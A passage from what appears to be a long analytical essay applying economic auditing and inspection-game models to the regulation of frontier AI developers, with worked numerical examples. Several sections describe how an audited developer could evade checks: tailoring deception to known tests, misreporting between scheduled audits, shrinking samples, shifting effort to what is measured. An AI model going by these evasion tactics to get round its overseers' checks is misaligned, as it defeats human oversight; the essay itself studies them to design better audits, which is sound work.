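A safe developer's expected loss from false alarms is 2.5 in every row. (In general it is *fG*/*d*, where *f* is the false alarm rate, so it doesn't depend on the penalty.) As penalties rise, the same average loss falls on fewer safe developers, until about one in 4,000 faces ruin because of a false alarm. A risk-averse company would find the last row much worse than the first, and might stay out of the market. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* proves that higher penalties can never hurt the rule-maker, but its model assumes that audits are always accurate.

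Bankruptcy limits the penalty as well. If a developer has only 50 to lose beyond the gain from the lie, a fine of 10,000 deters no better than a fine of 50, and the regulator has to inspect 36 percent of "safe" reports. Border and Sobel cap every payment at the taxpayer's wealth for this reason.

They also point to legal limits on punishment, since courts would stop a manager who tortured subordinates and the US constitution forbids torturing tax evaders. Courts may weaken financial penalties too. If judges uphold a fine of 10,000 in only one case in a hundred, a developer that cares only about its average loss will treat it like a certain fine of 100.

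A developer may also be able to leave the jurisdiction. In *Mechanism Design with Costly Inspection*, Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann (2024) model a contractor that can walk away even after an inspection, so no punishment can leave it worse off than having no contract. They note that without this limit, the buyer could get its ideal outcome at almost no cost by hardly ever inspecting. A developer would give up little by leaving a small market, so threats from that market's regulator may deter less than the same threats from the EU or the US. The regulator would then have to inspect more often to compensate.

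### Rewards and refusals

If punishment is limited, the rule-maker can reward honesty instead. In Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann's model, a contractor knows its own production cost, and the buyer can pay to learn it before production starts. In the best contract, an uninspected contractor receives only the cost it reported, and one that passes an inspection receives a bonus. The buyer never inspects any report with certainty, because that would cost too much. It also orders less than the efficient quantity from contractors that report high costs, which makes overstating costs less profitable. The chance of inspection does not always rise with the reported cost.

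A bonus works only if it goes to a developer who would otherwise lie, so the regulator would have to reward unsafe developers for admitting the problem, perhaps with a faster review once they have fixed it. Rewarding safe developers for passing an inspection would not make unsafe ones confess. Suppose the regulator in the example cannot fine anyone but inspects every "safe" report. Lying is then worth 4 to an unsafe developer, so a reward of just over 4 would make admitting the problem the better choice. The inspections cost 2.7 per developer on average and the rewards about 0.4, for a total of 3.1, compared with 5 when the regulator relies on information alone. A safe developer would not pretend to have a problem, because it would give up 20 to collect 4.

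Paying developers to confess that they are unsafe reduces their incentive to spend on safety. The calculation above leaves out this effect because it takes as given which developers are unsafe, just as Border and Sobel take each taxpayer's wealth as given.

Sometimes the rule-maker can only grant or refuse requests. According to Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman (2014) were the first to study audits in allocation without money. Their model has a single award and similar applicants, and the planner knows how the applicants' private values are distributed. The planner can check an applicant before making the award and refuse it if it lied. An applicant with a fair chance of winning honestly therefore risks that chance by lying, but only a certain check will deter an applicant with no honest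 chance, because it has nothing to lose.

If the planner can check only after making the award, a liar gets some of the benefit before being checked. A regulator that can withhold approval but cannot impose large fines should therefore inspect before release. An unsafe developer that expects to be refused if it reports honestly is like an applicant with no chance of winning the award honestly, because neither loses anything by lying if refusal is the only penalty. Refusal alone will therefore deter such a developer only if inspections are certain to happen and very accurate.

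### Who lies, and which reports to leave alone

When there are more than two possible reports, the rule-maker must decide how to spread inspections among them. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, a very large population of applicants makes claims, and higher claims bring higher payments. An audit always exposes a false claim, and the penalty is at least as large as the payment.

The applicants then divide at a threshold, which is the average value of the most profitable lie after allowing for the chance of a penalty. If that value is 1.5, applicants entitled to less than 1.5 lie and those entitled to more tell the truth. A lie is worth the same whatever the liar is truly entitled to, so all liars choose from the same set of most profitable claims.

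The lowest claims need no audits, because a liar could get more another way. For each higher claim, the rule-maker should raise the audit probability only until making the claim falsely is no better than the liar's alternatives. Any further audits would be wasted, since liars would already have switched to a different claim. Border and Sobel similarly conclude that there is no reason to audit a report that attracts nobody.

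The regulator also has to plan for the worst equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pattern of reports in which nobody can do better by changing their own report, and one audit rule may allow several. In one example from the paper, half the applicants are entitled to 1 and half to 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4. If the rule-maker audits exactly a quarter of the claims for 2, an applicant entitled to 1 does equally well by lying or telling the truth. If all such applicants lie, the rule-maker's payoff is 0.25. With slightly more auditing they all tell the truth, and the payoff is nearly 1.875. A regulator that assumes indifferent developers will be honest therefore risks a large loss to avoid a little extra auditing. For the same reason, the 21 percent in the main example means slightly more than 20.8 percent.

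It can also be right to tolerate lies. In a simulation with three types of applicant, the best policy when most are entitled to the top payment is to let everyone claim it, because enforcing honesty would mean auditing many truthful claims. Similarly, in the main example, approving every developer without inspection loses less than deterring the few unsafe ones when the prior probability that a developer is unsafe is below about 0.006. If a wrongful approval lost 1,000 instead of 100, that threshold would fall to about 0.0006, so tolerating lies is rarely justified when a wrongful approval could be catastrophic.

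### A fixed number of auditors

An agency with a fixed number of trained staff often cannot add an inspection when it wants one. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies a principal that can check only *k* of *n* agents, at no extra cost. Each agent wants the largest possible allocation, and only the agent knows how much the principal would ideally give it. The paper's main example is carbon permits.

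The best rule sets a cutoff for each firm. A firm that asks for less than its cutoff receives a basic allowance equal to the cutoff and faces no audit. A firm that asks for more enters a pool from which auditors choose at random. If an audit confirms its request, it receives the full amount, and if the audit exposes a lie, it receives nothing. Unaudited firms in the pool receive less than they asked for, even though they told the truth. This reduction makes large requests less tempting without using any auditors.

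Brzustowski and Erlanson acknowledge that the last feature may look unfair, but AI regulators could adopt a version of it. For example, they could permit a limited release without an audit and a full release only after one. This would work only if a limited release were much less dangerous than a full one, which is plausible when the risk is misuse by customers, but less plausible when the risk is that someone steals the model or that it causes harm inside the company.

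In the main example, approval is all or nothing and one audit team must cover every developer that reports "safe". With four developers, the team can inspect each with a probability of 25 percent, which is enough to deter lying, but a fifth developer lowers the probability to 20 percent, which is too low. The regulator could restore deterrence by raising the penalty above 105 or the detection rate above about 83 percent, either of which might be easier than hiring a second team. The team must also wait for all the reports before choosing whom to inspect. Otherwise, a developer that reports while the team is busy can lie safely.

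As the number of agents grows, Brzustowski and Erlanson's model converges to ordinary costly state verification, because an agency that oversees many agents can predict how many audits it will need. The difference between the two models matters when there are few developers, because an agency might have nothing to inspect for months and then receive three release requests in a week.

### Fewer checks over time

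A regulator that deals with the same developers repeatedly can also punish a liar by excluding it from future approvals. In Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet's model, a planner awards one item in each of *T* rounds to one of *K* agents. The planner cannot charge or fine anyone and does not know how much each agent usually values the item. It can audit a winner only after the award, and it ignores a proven liar's claims from then on.

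An agent stays honest if the audit probability multiplied by its expected future winnings exceeds what it could gain by lying now. Auditing at a fixed rate is wasteful because early in the game agents have so much to lose that a very small chance of an audit deters them. Dai and colleagues therefore make the audit probability roughly inversely proportional to the number of rounds left. The expected number of audits over *T* rounds then grows with the logarithm of *T*, rather than in proportion to *T* as it does at a fixed rate.

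For two agents who each win half the time and an item worth at least 0.5, the formula sets the audit probability at 80 divided by the number of rounds left, capped at 1. After an initial period for learning how often each agent wins, the planner audits about 470 times over 10,000 rounds and about 650 times over 100,000. The planner also asks the agents to flag any estimate of a winner's success rate that looks biased, and the rules give them an incentive to answer honestly.

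The result is much less useful to a regulator of frontier AI. With five developers that win equally often, the same formula gives 1,040 divided by the number of rounds left, so a regulator that expects to make a few dozen release decisions would inspect every one. The constants come from a proof, and a practical rule might need fewer audits, but logarithmic growth in the number of audits avoids many inspections only when there are thousands of decisions.

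The guarantee also allows some mistakes, since it only limits the total loss from misallocation to *K*<sup>2</sup>, where the most that can be lost in one round is 1. With five agents, the planner could lose the equivalent of 25 completely wrong decisions. That loss would be acceptable for a food bank but not for a regulator trying to prevent a catastrophe. Permanent exclusion is also a doubtful threat when there are only five developers, because a government may depend on the one it would have to exclude.

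### A few developers and rare catastrophes

Lying is easier to detect in a large population. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, the rule-maker knows what mix of claims an honest population would make, so an unusual mix shows that somebody is lying. With only five developers, each with a 0.1 prior probability of being unsafe, all five would honestly report "safe" 59 percent of the time, so unanimous "safe" reports are little evidence of whether the developers are honest. The paper leaves small populations and unreliable audits as open problems.

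These models also assume that developers know whether they are safe. Suppose half of the unsafe developers in the main example mistakenly believe that they are safe. Inspecting 21 percent of "safe" reports deters the rest from lying, but the regulator still approves most of the mistaken developers, and its total loss rises from 0.56 to about 4.8. Inspecting every "safe" report would reduce that loss to about 3.9. The deterrence formula therefore gives only a minimum inspection rate, and the value of the information from inspections may justify a much higher one.

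The developer also partly controls the detection rate *d*. A developer that plans its deception around the expected tests might reduce *d* from 0.8 to 0.15. With a penalty of 100, even a certain audit does not deter lying once *d* falls below one in six. Raising the penalty would help, but changing the tests without notice might help more, because the developer could no longer be sure what to hide.

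The deterrence condition depends on what the developer gains by lying, not on the harm a catastrophe would cause. That gain may be very large if early release decides who dominates the market. With *F* at 100 and *d* at 0.8, deterrence becomes impossible once *G* exceeds 400. Catastrophic harm makes a failure of deterrence worse, but it gives the developer no additional reason to be honest unless the developer expects to suffer from that harm itself.

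A regulator also could not easily tell from experience that its inspections were too rare to deter lying. Suppose every unsafe developer lies and the single audit team inspects one "safe" report a year. Each inspection has a 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 percent chance of exposing a lie, so ten years of inspections would have a 43 percent chance of finding nothing.

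## Models in which the regulator cannot promise to inspect

If inspections deter every lie, as they do in the main example when the regulator inspects about 21 percent of "safe" reports, they find nothing, so the regulator is tempted to stop. But once developers expect the inspections to stop, they start lying again, which gives the regulator a reason to inspect.

### The inspection game

Game theorists call this loop the inspection game. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's version, from *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), a citizen gains *g* from a crime and loses *p* if caught, while inspecting costs the inspector *k* and catching a criminal earns *r*. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If citizens always offend, inspectors always inspect, but then citizens stop offending, inspectors stop inspecting, and citizens offend again. The only equilibrium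 is mixed, meaning that each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its two options. Citizens offend with probability *k*/*r*, and inspectors inspect with probability *g*/*p*.

The main example has a similar equilibrium. Inspecting a false "safe" report has a 0.8 chance of preventing a loss of 100, so it is worth 80. At a cost of 3, inspections break even when 3/80, or 3.75 percent, of "safe" reports are false. If a share *x* of unsafe developers lie, that happens when

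0.1*x* / (0.9 + 0.1*x*) = 0.0375,

which gives an *x* of about 0.35. By the deterrence condition, developers are indifferent between lying and confessing when the regulator inspects about 21 percent of "safe" reports.

The regulator inspects as often as it would if it could commit to inspecting, but 35 percent of unsafe developers still lie. Its expected loss is about 3.5 per developer, with 2.9 from wrongful approvals and 0.6 from inspections. If it could commit, its expected loss would be only 0.56.

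The regulator, however, never inspects developers with good reputations. If the prior probability that a developer is unsafe is below 3.75 percent, an inspection would not be worth its cost even if every unsafe developer lied. Because they face no inspections, all unsafe developers in this range lie. At a prior of 3 percent, the regulator loses 3, whereas a binding promise to inspect would cut the loss to about 0.6.

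### Why higher penalties may not reduce lying

Suppose the regulator doubles the penalty *F* from 100 to 200. Developers would stop lying if the inspection rate stayed the same. But the regulator would then cut inspections to about 11 percent of "safe" reports, the point at which lying becomes tempting again. The lying rate would still be 35 percent, because it depends only on when an inspection is worthwhile for the regulator, which the penalty does not affect. Spending on inspections would fall by about 0.27, and losses from undetected lies would rise by the same amount.

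| Version of the example | Unsafe developers that lie | "Safe" reports inspected | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator can keep its promise | 0% | 21% | 0.56 |
| Regulator cannot promise | 35% | 21% | 3.5 |
| Cannot promise, penalty of 200 | 35% | 11% | 3.5 |
| Cannot promise, inspection costs 1 | 11% | 21% | 1.1 |
| Cannot promise, wrongful approval loses 1,000 | 3.4% | 21% | 3.4 |

In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990), Tsebelis argued that tougher penalties change how the police behave but not the amount of crime. A later article, *Penalty and Crime* (1993), reached the same result from two other models of police and public. Other modellers disagreed. The paradox depends on the regulator being unable to promise inspections. A regulator that can bind itself gets the full benefit of a higher penalty, because it can inspect less without tempting anyone to break the rules.

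Ishikawa and Fontanari argue that high penalties do reduce crime after all in finite populations where people copy whoever is doing better. Chance eventually eliminates one of the strategies, and a high penalty makes it more likely to be crime. Light penalties, only slightly larger than the gain from crime, also work well, and intermediate ones do worst. When inspectors are very scarce, the size of the penalty again makes no difference. I would not rely on this result for AI developers. In the model, crime that has died out can never return because nobody is left to copy, but a company can think of lying without seeing a competitor do it.

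Honest mistakes give the regulator a more convincing reason to inspect without a binding promise. If half of the unsafe developers mistakenly believe they are safe, 5.3 percent of "safe" reports are wrong even when nobody lies, which is above the 3.75 percent at which an inspection breaks even. The regulator then wants to inspect every "safe" report for the information alone, which deters the other unsafe developers from lying. A binding promise could not improve on this. In this example, the regulator needs no commitment once about 35 percent of unsafe developers mistakenly believe they are safe.

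Wanting to learn about future risk can also give a regulator a reason to inspect. In Che, Kim and Mierendorff's *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2026), risk switches between high and low without announcement, and opportunities for violations arise only when it is high. The regulator learns about the risk only by inspecting. A short-sighted regulator inspects only when its current estimate of the risk justifies the cost. In the long run it does no better than one that ignores its data, because it stops inspecting as soon as the risk seems low and so never learns enough to benefit from inspecting less.

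A far-sighted regulator keeps inspecting at a reduced rate because it wants to know when the risk returns. Those it inspects know this and commit fewer violations, and higher penalties again reduce violations. The model assumes a large population of potential violators who each act rarely, so none of them worries about what the regulator will learn from catching them, whereas five developers that deal with the regulator every year would.

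### Promising standards instead of inspections

*Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) separates a regulator's promise about what standard it will impose from its promise about when it will inspect. In the model, the regulator caps a firm's emissions. Only the firm knows its limit, the lowest cap under which it would stay in business. The regulator wants to set the cap exactly at that limit, while the firm wants a looser one. There are no fines or subsidies. An inspection costs money and always reveals the limit. The firm can choose to close, whatever cap it gets.

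A regulator that can make both promises divides firms into three groups. It gives the cleanest firms a common cap and never inspects them. It inspects firms in the middle group at random. Truthful firms in this group get a looser cap than they need, whether or not they are inspected, but those that are inspected get a looser cap than uninspected firms that filed the same report. The regulator grants this extra allowance after inspection because a firm that lied would not receive it. It offers the dirtiest firms a cap that they will reject, since serving them is not worth the inspection or the slack that other firms would claim by imitating them.

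No sizeable group of firms faces certain inspection, because the regulator could inspect such a group slightly less often, save money and adjust the caps to keep the firms honest. However, the reward for truthful firms is hard to promise, because once the inspection is over, the regulator knows that the firm could have managed with less.

An invented example shows what happens when the regulator cannot promise to inspect. Firms' limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Keeping a firm in business is worth 48 to the regulator for the cleanest firm, falling steadily to 8 for the dirtiest. A cap that is too loose by *s* does harm of 100*s*<sup>2</sup>, and an inspection costs 16. If the regulator cannot inspect at random, its best rule is to give firms with limits below 0.4 a cap of 0.4 without inspection, inspect every firm between 0.4 and 0.8 and cap it at its limit, and turn away the rest.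 This rule is worth an average of 17.1 per firm.

But when a firm in the middle group asks for its inspection, the regulator would rather skip it. Inspecting these firms is worth 24 − 16 = 8 each on average, whereas giving them all a cap of 0.8 without inspection is worth 18.7. The clean firms would then ask for the looser cap as well. A regulator that cannot promise anything ends up setting a single cap of about 0.52 and inspecting no one, which is worth 14.9 per firm.

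Suppose the regulator can commit only to standards. It can then announce that any firm that asks for an inspection and does not get one will face a cap no firm can meet. Skipping the inspection would drive the firm out and leave the regulator with a payoff of 0, so it prefers to inspect and get 8. Ahmadzadeh proves that this harsh default always achieves the best outcome available without random inspections. The regulator cannot do better by randomising, because without a promise it would randomise only if it were indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, and it would then do equally well by inspecting every time.

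Committing only to inspections is sometimes worse. The firms that the regulator meant to turn away file the same report as the clean ones, so the regulator may be tempted to loosen the cap and let some of them in. To remove the temptation, it may have to inspect the more promising of these firms, so that the rest are not worth admitting. When no firms are worth turning away, this problem disappears and the two kinds of commitment give the same result. Without either commitment, Ahmadzadeh's best equilibrium with finitely many intervals still separates uninspected, inspected and rejected firms, but an inspection has to be worth its cost when the regulator orders it, and no inspection in the example meets this condition.

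Real agencies can often commit to standards or to inspections, but not to both. Ahmadzadeh's example of a regulator committed to standards is the US Environmental Protection Agency, which enforces emission limits written into federal law but cannot guarantee how often it will inspect, because Congress sets its budget every year and priorities change with each administration. The EU's carbon market had the opposite problem between 2005 and 2007. Installations had to undergo outside verification, but governments under pressure from industry gave out so many free allowances that the carbon price fell almost to zero.

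For AI developers, the harsh default would be a rule that nobody may release a model without an inspection. In the main example, a regulator that skipped the inspection of an honest developer would block its model and lose 10, so inspecting at a cost of 3 is better. The regulator therefore inspects every "safe" report, nobody lies, and the expected loss is 2.7. This is lower than 3.5 but well above 0.56, because the regulator can no longer save money by inspecting only some reports at random.

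The rule works only if the regulator minds blocking a safe product. An agency that loses nothing from delay could let applications pile up. The rule also depends on accurate inspections. Ahmadzadeh contrasts the model with Jeffrey Banks's 1989 work, in which inspections sometimes fail and all agents send the same uninformative message.

### Announcing how often, concealing what

*Inspection games* (2002), a handbook survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, treats commitment as leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and is bound by it. In the main example, announcing the 21 percent rate and keeping to it cuts the regulator's loss from 3.5 to 0.56. The developers are no worse off, because the unsafe ones gained nothing on average from lying before. However, *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012) finds that an enforcer can sometimes do better by waiting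 to see how much non-compliance there is than by committing first.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares announced and concealed inspections of companies that must delete people's data. Removing a person's influence from a trained model makes the model less accurate, so the company chooses how thoroughly to do it. The auditor chooses how many statistical tests to run and fines the company if any test fails. The company makes its choice after the auditor if the number of tests is announced, and at the same time as the auditor if it is concealed.

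Announcing always gives the auditor a higher payoff. In simulations based on a small classifier of handwritten digits, it raised the auditor's payoff by up to 563 percent and the operator's by up to 41 percent. But the auditor's payoff adds fine revenue to a measure of deletion. An auditor that cares enough about revenue promises fewer tests, and the operator then deletes less thoroughly. More tests generally make an operator worse off, so when both sides gain from the announcement, the people whose data should have been deleted are probably worse off. The model therefore supports binding announcements by a safety regulator, but the regulator should set the number of tests by the harm it wants to prevent.

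A regulator can announce how many inspections it will make without announcing what each will examine. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor examines 8 of a company's 20 controls and detects 80 percent of the faulty ones it examines, so it has a 32 percent chance of finding a given fault in one audit and a 69 percent chance over three. These figures assume that the company cannot predict which controls the auditor will choose. If it could, it would keep those 8 in order and neglect the other 12, and the audit would find nothing.

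The same goes for tests of a model. A developer that knows which test is coming may be able to cut the detection rate to 0.15, which is so low that even inspecting every "safe" report would not deter it. If it has to guess among four tests and can prepare for only one, the average detection rate is about 0.64, and inspecting 26 percent of "safe" reports is enough to deter it.

Che and colleagues give another reason to keep past findings private. If potential violators see the same inspection history as the regulator, they can tell when it is least suspicious and commit violations then. This eliminates the extra deterrence from the regulator's curiosity. Keeping findings private conflicts with transparency, however, because outsiders need some record of inspections to know whether the regulator is keeping its word. Publishing the number of completed inspections while withholding the targeting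 data would be a reasonable compromise.

### When better monitoring only produces a backlog

In the table above, cheaper inspections reduce lying, which suggests giving some of the work to AI. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) finds that partial measures can fail. In its model, a regulator commits to a detection technology. When the regulator catches a firm, the firm can either stop the harmful conduct or pay to redesign it so that the regulator has to detect it again. Because sanctions are limited, there are three possible equilibria: the firm complies from the start, it does harm until the regulator detects it and then stops, or it keeps redesigning indefinitely.

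Investment in monitoring changes the firm's behaviour only above a threshold. Below it, the regulator catches more violations, but the firm replaces each one with a new version of the same conduct, so the workload grows while total harm may not fall. The threshold rises if the firm also uses AI to make redesign cheaper. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, which applies the argument to competition law, stresses how quickly an agency learns to recognise these new versions. An AI developer ordered to stop hiding one unfavourable test could likewise find another way to make its results look better.

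Human review creates a second bottleneck. Suppose a monitor scans 10,000 records a month, of which 10 show real violations, and staff can review 100 flagged records. If the monitor detects 80 percent of violations and has a false alarm rate of 2 percent, it flags about 208 records. Staff can review fewer than half of these, so they find only 38 percent of the violations. A more sensitive monitor that detects 95 percent but doubles the false alarm rate flags about 409 records, and the share of violations found falls to 23 percent. Keeping the original monitor and halving its false alarm rate would raise the share to 74 percent. Jin and colleagues therefore conclude that when review capacity is the constraint, the false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate.

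### Ways to make the promise credible

The simplest commitment device is a law that fixes the inspection rate. India's data protection rules, for example, require a yearly independent audit of the companies they class as significant. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that the length of the audit cycle matters less than the detection rate within it. A regulator that must inspect can still save money by inspecting badly. If careless inspection halves the detection rate in the main example to 0.4, the inspection rate needed to deter lying doubles to 42 percent. A statutory rate of 21 percent would then be too low to deter anyone, even if the regulator met it.

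Funding a standing team can help where a legal duty is easy to evade. If the team is paid whether or not it inspects, the regulator saves little by skipping an inspection. If the remaining cost of each inspection were 0.3 instead of 3, only about 3.4 percent of unsafe developers would lie. This requires secure funding, which the Environmental Protection Agency lacks.

Random inspection is cheaper than inspecting everyone, but outsiders find it hard to check. Ahmadzadeh notes that a court would struggle to establish that an agency had broken a promise to act at random. With five "safe" reports a year and a promised inspection rate of 21 percent, an honest regulator would carry out no inspections in 31 percent of years. The public could be reasonably sure that the regulator was not keeping its promise only after about three years without an inspection. A public lottery held after the developers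 have filed their reports would solve this, because everyone could see which developer was drawn and ask whether the inspection took place. The auditors would have to start at once and keep their choice of tests secret.

A developer could also request the inspection. Ahmadzadeh shows that requiring the regulator to inspect any firm that asks is enough to achieve the best outcome without random inspections, provided an inspection is worth its cost even for the least efficient firm. Refusing a request leaves clear evidence, so this promise is easier to enforce than a promise to inspect at random.

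Finally, the regulator can delegate inspections to auditors whose pay depends on what they find. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a version of the inspection game in which one AI model answers questions and another decides whether to check the answers. In equilibrium, the share of good answers depends on the checker's rewards and costs, and penalties for bad answers affect only how often it checks. The equilibrium is unstable in training, so the researchers keep adjusting the rewards as the models learn.

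Suppose the auditor in the main example pays for its own inspections and receives 1,000 for every lie it exposes. Only 3.4 percent of unsafe developers then lie, and the regulator's total loss, including the bounties, falls to about 0.85. The regulator would have to confirm each finding before paying, because with a false alarm rate of 0.1, an auditor paid for every alarm would earn an average of 100 each time it inspected a safe developer.

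Collusion is harder to prevent. A lying developer loses 120 if exposed (the lost gain plus the penalty), so it would pay the auditor up to that much to stay silent. Agarwal and colleagues mention an older proposal to pay enforcers enough to make such bribes pointless, which here means a bounty of at least 120. But once the bounty exceeds about 103, an unsafe developer and an auditor can profit by staging a lie, exposing it and splitting the money. No bounty rules out both schemes, so the regulator would still have to watch its auditors. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*, reached the opposite conclusion about paying inspectors, so the benefit of paying them must depend on how the game is set up.

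## Models of which evidence to demand

The models so far mostly treat an inspection as one test with a given detection rate, but a real auditor has to choose among many tests and documents.

### One check for two claims

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a speaker who wants a request granted and a listener who can check only one of two relevant facts. The listener cannot punish lies, so a speaker with a bad case always claims to have a good one.

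Suppose a regulator should approve a model only if it refuses to help with bioweapons and its developer can protect it from theft. The audit team has time to check only one of these claims. Ninety percent of developers satisfy both, 6 percent fail only on bioweapons and 4 percent fail only on security. As in the main example, a wrongful approval loses 100 and a wrongful block loses 10. If the team always checks the bioweapons claim, it approves every developer that lies about security, and the expected loss is 0.04 × 100 = 4. Always checking security loses 6, choosing which claim to check by coin toss loses 5, and blocking everyone loses 9.

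No rule has an expected loss below 4. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the regulator's chances of a mistake add up to at least 1 across three developers: one that satisfies both conditions, one that fails only the first and one that fails only the second. Either the regulator sometimes blocks the good developer, or a bad one can file the same report and get through whenever the regulator checks the true claim. Since the regulator can't avoid every mistake, it should accept those with the smallest expected loss, which is probability times loss. If a stolen model caused a loss of 200 instead of 100, leaving security unchecked would have an expected loss of 8, and the team should check security instead.

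Sometimes the regulator should let the developer choose the evidence. In another of their examples, two scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the listener wants to accept when they add up to at least 1. If the listener checks the first score and accepts when it is above a half, the decision is wrong a quarter of the time. If the speaker picks which score to show and the listener demands at least two-thirds, the decision is wrong a sixth of the time. Letting the speaker choose works here because a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on the other. It would fail for the bioweapons and security claims, because each bad developer would point to the condition it satisfies.

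Random checks help in other cases. Suppose a system is safe if at least two of its three safeguards work, and all eight combinations of working and broken safeguards are equally likely. The developer names two safeguards that it claims work, and the regulator tests one of them at random. The regulator is wrong 3 times in 16, compared with 4 in 16 under the best rule without randomness. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) shows that randomly checking a single dimension can even reveal everything the sender knows, though only for some kinds of payoff.

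These rules are also easier to keep than a promise to inspect, because the listener has one check to use and saves nothing by skipping it. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that after hearing the speaker's claim, the listener has no reason to depart from the best rule. Claims can be informative even when the listener promises nothing. In *Checking Cheap Talk* (2025), the speaker wants the same decision whatever the facts are, yet there are equilibria in which it truthfully says which dimensions are its best and the listener checks one of them.

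The calculations above take the developer's weaknesses as given. If unsafe developers can choose which weakness to fix and know that the team always checks bioweapons, they will all fix that weakness and neglect security. The expected loss then rises from 4 to 10, which is no better than approving everyone, while the expected loss from the coin toss stays at 5.

### Developers fix what the auditor watches

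In effort shifting, the developer improves whatever the audit measures and neglects the rest. Penalties for misreporting do not prevent this, because the developer need not make any false statement.

*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, revised in July 2026, works out how an auditor should divide its attention when a developer reacts in this way. The auditor moves first, announcing how it will divide its capacity for follow-up investigations and its privacy budget among several types of harm. The share of the privacy budget given to a harm determines how accurately the auditor can measure it. A harm's observability, a score between 0 and 1, is its share of follow-up multiplied by the accuracy of its measurement.

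The developer sees these scores and decides how much effort to put into reducing each harm. It minimises the cost of its effort plus the harm that shows up in the audit, ignoring any other harm. In the paper's worked example, effort *m* shrinks a harm to e<sup>−*m*</sup> of its original size and costs *m*<sup>2</sup>/2. The developer therefore raises its effort until *m* = *η*e<sup>−*m*</sup>, where *η* is the observability score, and makes no effort if *η* is zero.

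The example has three harms, each of size 1 before any effort. Society considers the first harm three times as important as each of the others. The auditor can split its resources equally among the harms or devote more to the first.

| Allocation | Harm | Share of follow-up | Accuracy | Developer's effort | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Each of the three | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
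| Weighted | Most important | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Weighted | Each of the other two | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The weighted split lowers total weighted harm by about 5 percent, from 4.19 to 3.97. It lowers the paper's main measure, the observability gap, by about 17 percent, from 3.31 to 2.74. The observability gap multiplies each remaining harm by its importance and by how far its observability falls short of 1.

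The 17 percent figure overstates the improvement. Even if the developer had not reacted, the gap would have fallen to about 2.73 because the auditor was paying more attention to the harm with the most weight. The actual improvement is 5 percent, and achieving it makes the other two harms worse. Putting all the resources into the first harm would improve both measures further, to a total weighted harm of 3.73 and a gap of 2.09, but the developer would then make no effort on the other two. A regulator that isn't confident in its weights should probably give every harm some minimum level of attention.

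Auditing each harm in proportion to its size is not always best. In the paper's counterexample, two harms have equal size and importance, so the proportional rule splits everything equally. At that split, accuracy is 0.86 on the first harm, which is easier to measure, and 0.63 on the second. A little more budget would improve accuracy more on the second harm, so the auditor should move some there. The gain is tiny, about half a percent of the gap if the follow-up shares stay equal, so the example does not show that the proportional rule loses much.

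In larger simulations with unequal weights, an algorithm that anticipates the developer's reaction produced a gap 13–20 percent smaller than allocating resources by importance alone did. All these numbers are synthetic. The researchers chose the cost and accuracy formulas, and nobody has tested whether real developers respond to an announced audit plan this way. The model also has only one round, and its developer cannot tamper with the measurements.

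### Misreporting between audits and outside the sample

With repeated audits, a company can also shift its misreporting to times when the auditor isn't checking. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a fairness measure in each of 12 rounds. When the auditor checks a round, it learns the true value and flags the report if the two differ by more than sampling error could explain. With a sample of 1,000 people and a reported value of 0.5, it flags differences above 0.031.

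A company that overstates the measure by 0.05 every time fails its first audit. But a company that knows the schedule can report honestly in the audited rounds and overstate in all the others, and it goes undetected under all five audit policies in the simulation. Harm is counted as the size of the misstatement times the number of people it affects, so if the auditor checks four of the twelve rounds, the harm in the other eight is 0.05 × 1,000 × 8 = 400.

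Burnat and Davidson expect a secret random schedule to remove this guarantee of escape, though they did not simulate one. A simple calculation supports them. If the auditor secretly picks four of the twelve rounds at random, a company that misreports in eight rounds escapes only if every audit falls on one of its four honest rounds, a 1 in 495 chance. A company that misreports in only one round still has a two in three chance of escaping.

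The company can also cheat by shrinking the audited population. If it reports on 100 people instead of 1,000, the margin for sampling error widens to 0.098 and the same overstatement of 0.05 passes every check. In the simulation, harm to people counted in the unaudited reports falls from 400 to 39, but harm to people the company left out of its samples rises from 0 to 534. An AI developer could do something similar by running a safety test on fewer prompts, or by leaving out languages in which the model behaves badly.

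Requiring a sample of at least 500 exposes the shrunken sample at the first audit, but also flags companies that really do have few users. It does nothing about misreporting between audits. Auditing every round after one suspicious result halves the harm from constant overstatement to 200, but misses the shrunken sample. An auditor therefore needs both a minimum sample size and an unpredictable schedule. Even after catching the company, the auditor does not learn what happened to the people the company left out, and the figure of 534 is the same under every policy. Burnat and Davidson chose their parameters to resemble published audits of content moderation in the EU, but the companies are simulated.

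### Tests that cover only some tasks

A regulator cannot ask for a test of a danger it has not thought of. In *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), Truong, Wang and colleagues study whether it can still give the developer a reason to work on such dangers. It cannot do so by publishing a fixed set of tests, because the developer's best response is to train for that set. Truong and colleagues prove that no published fixed set can guarantee good performance on the tasks it omits.

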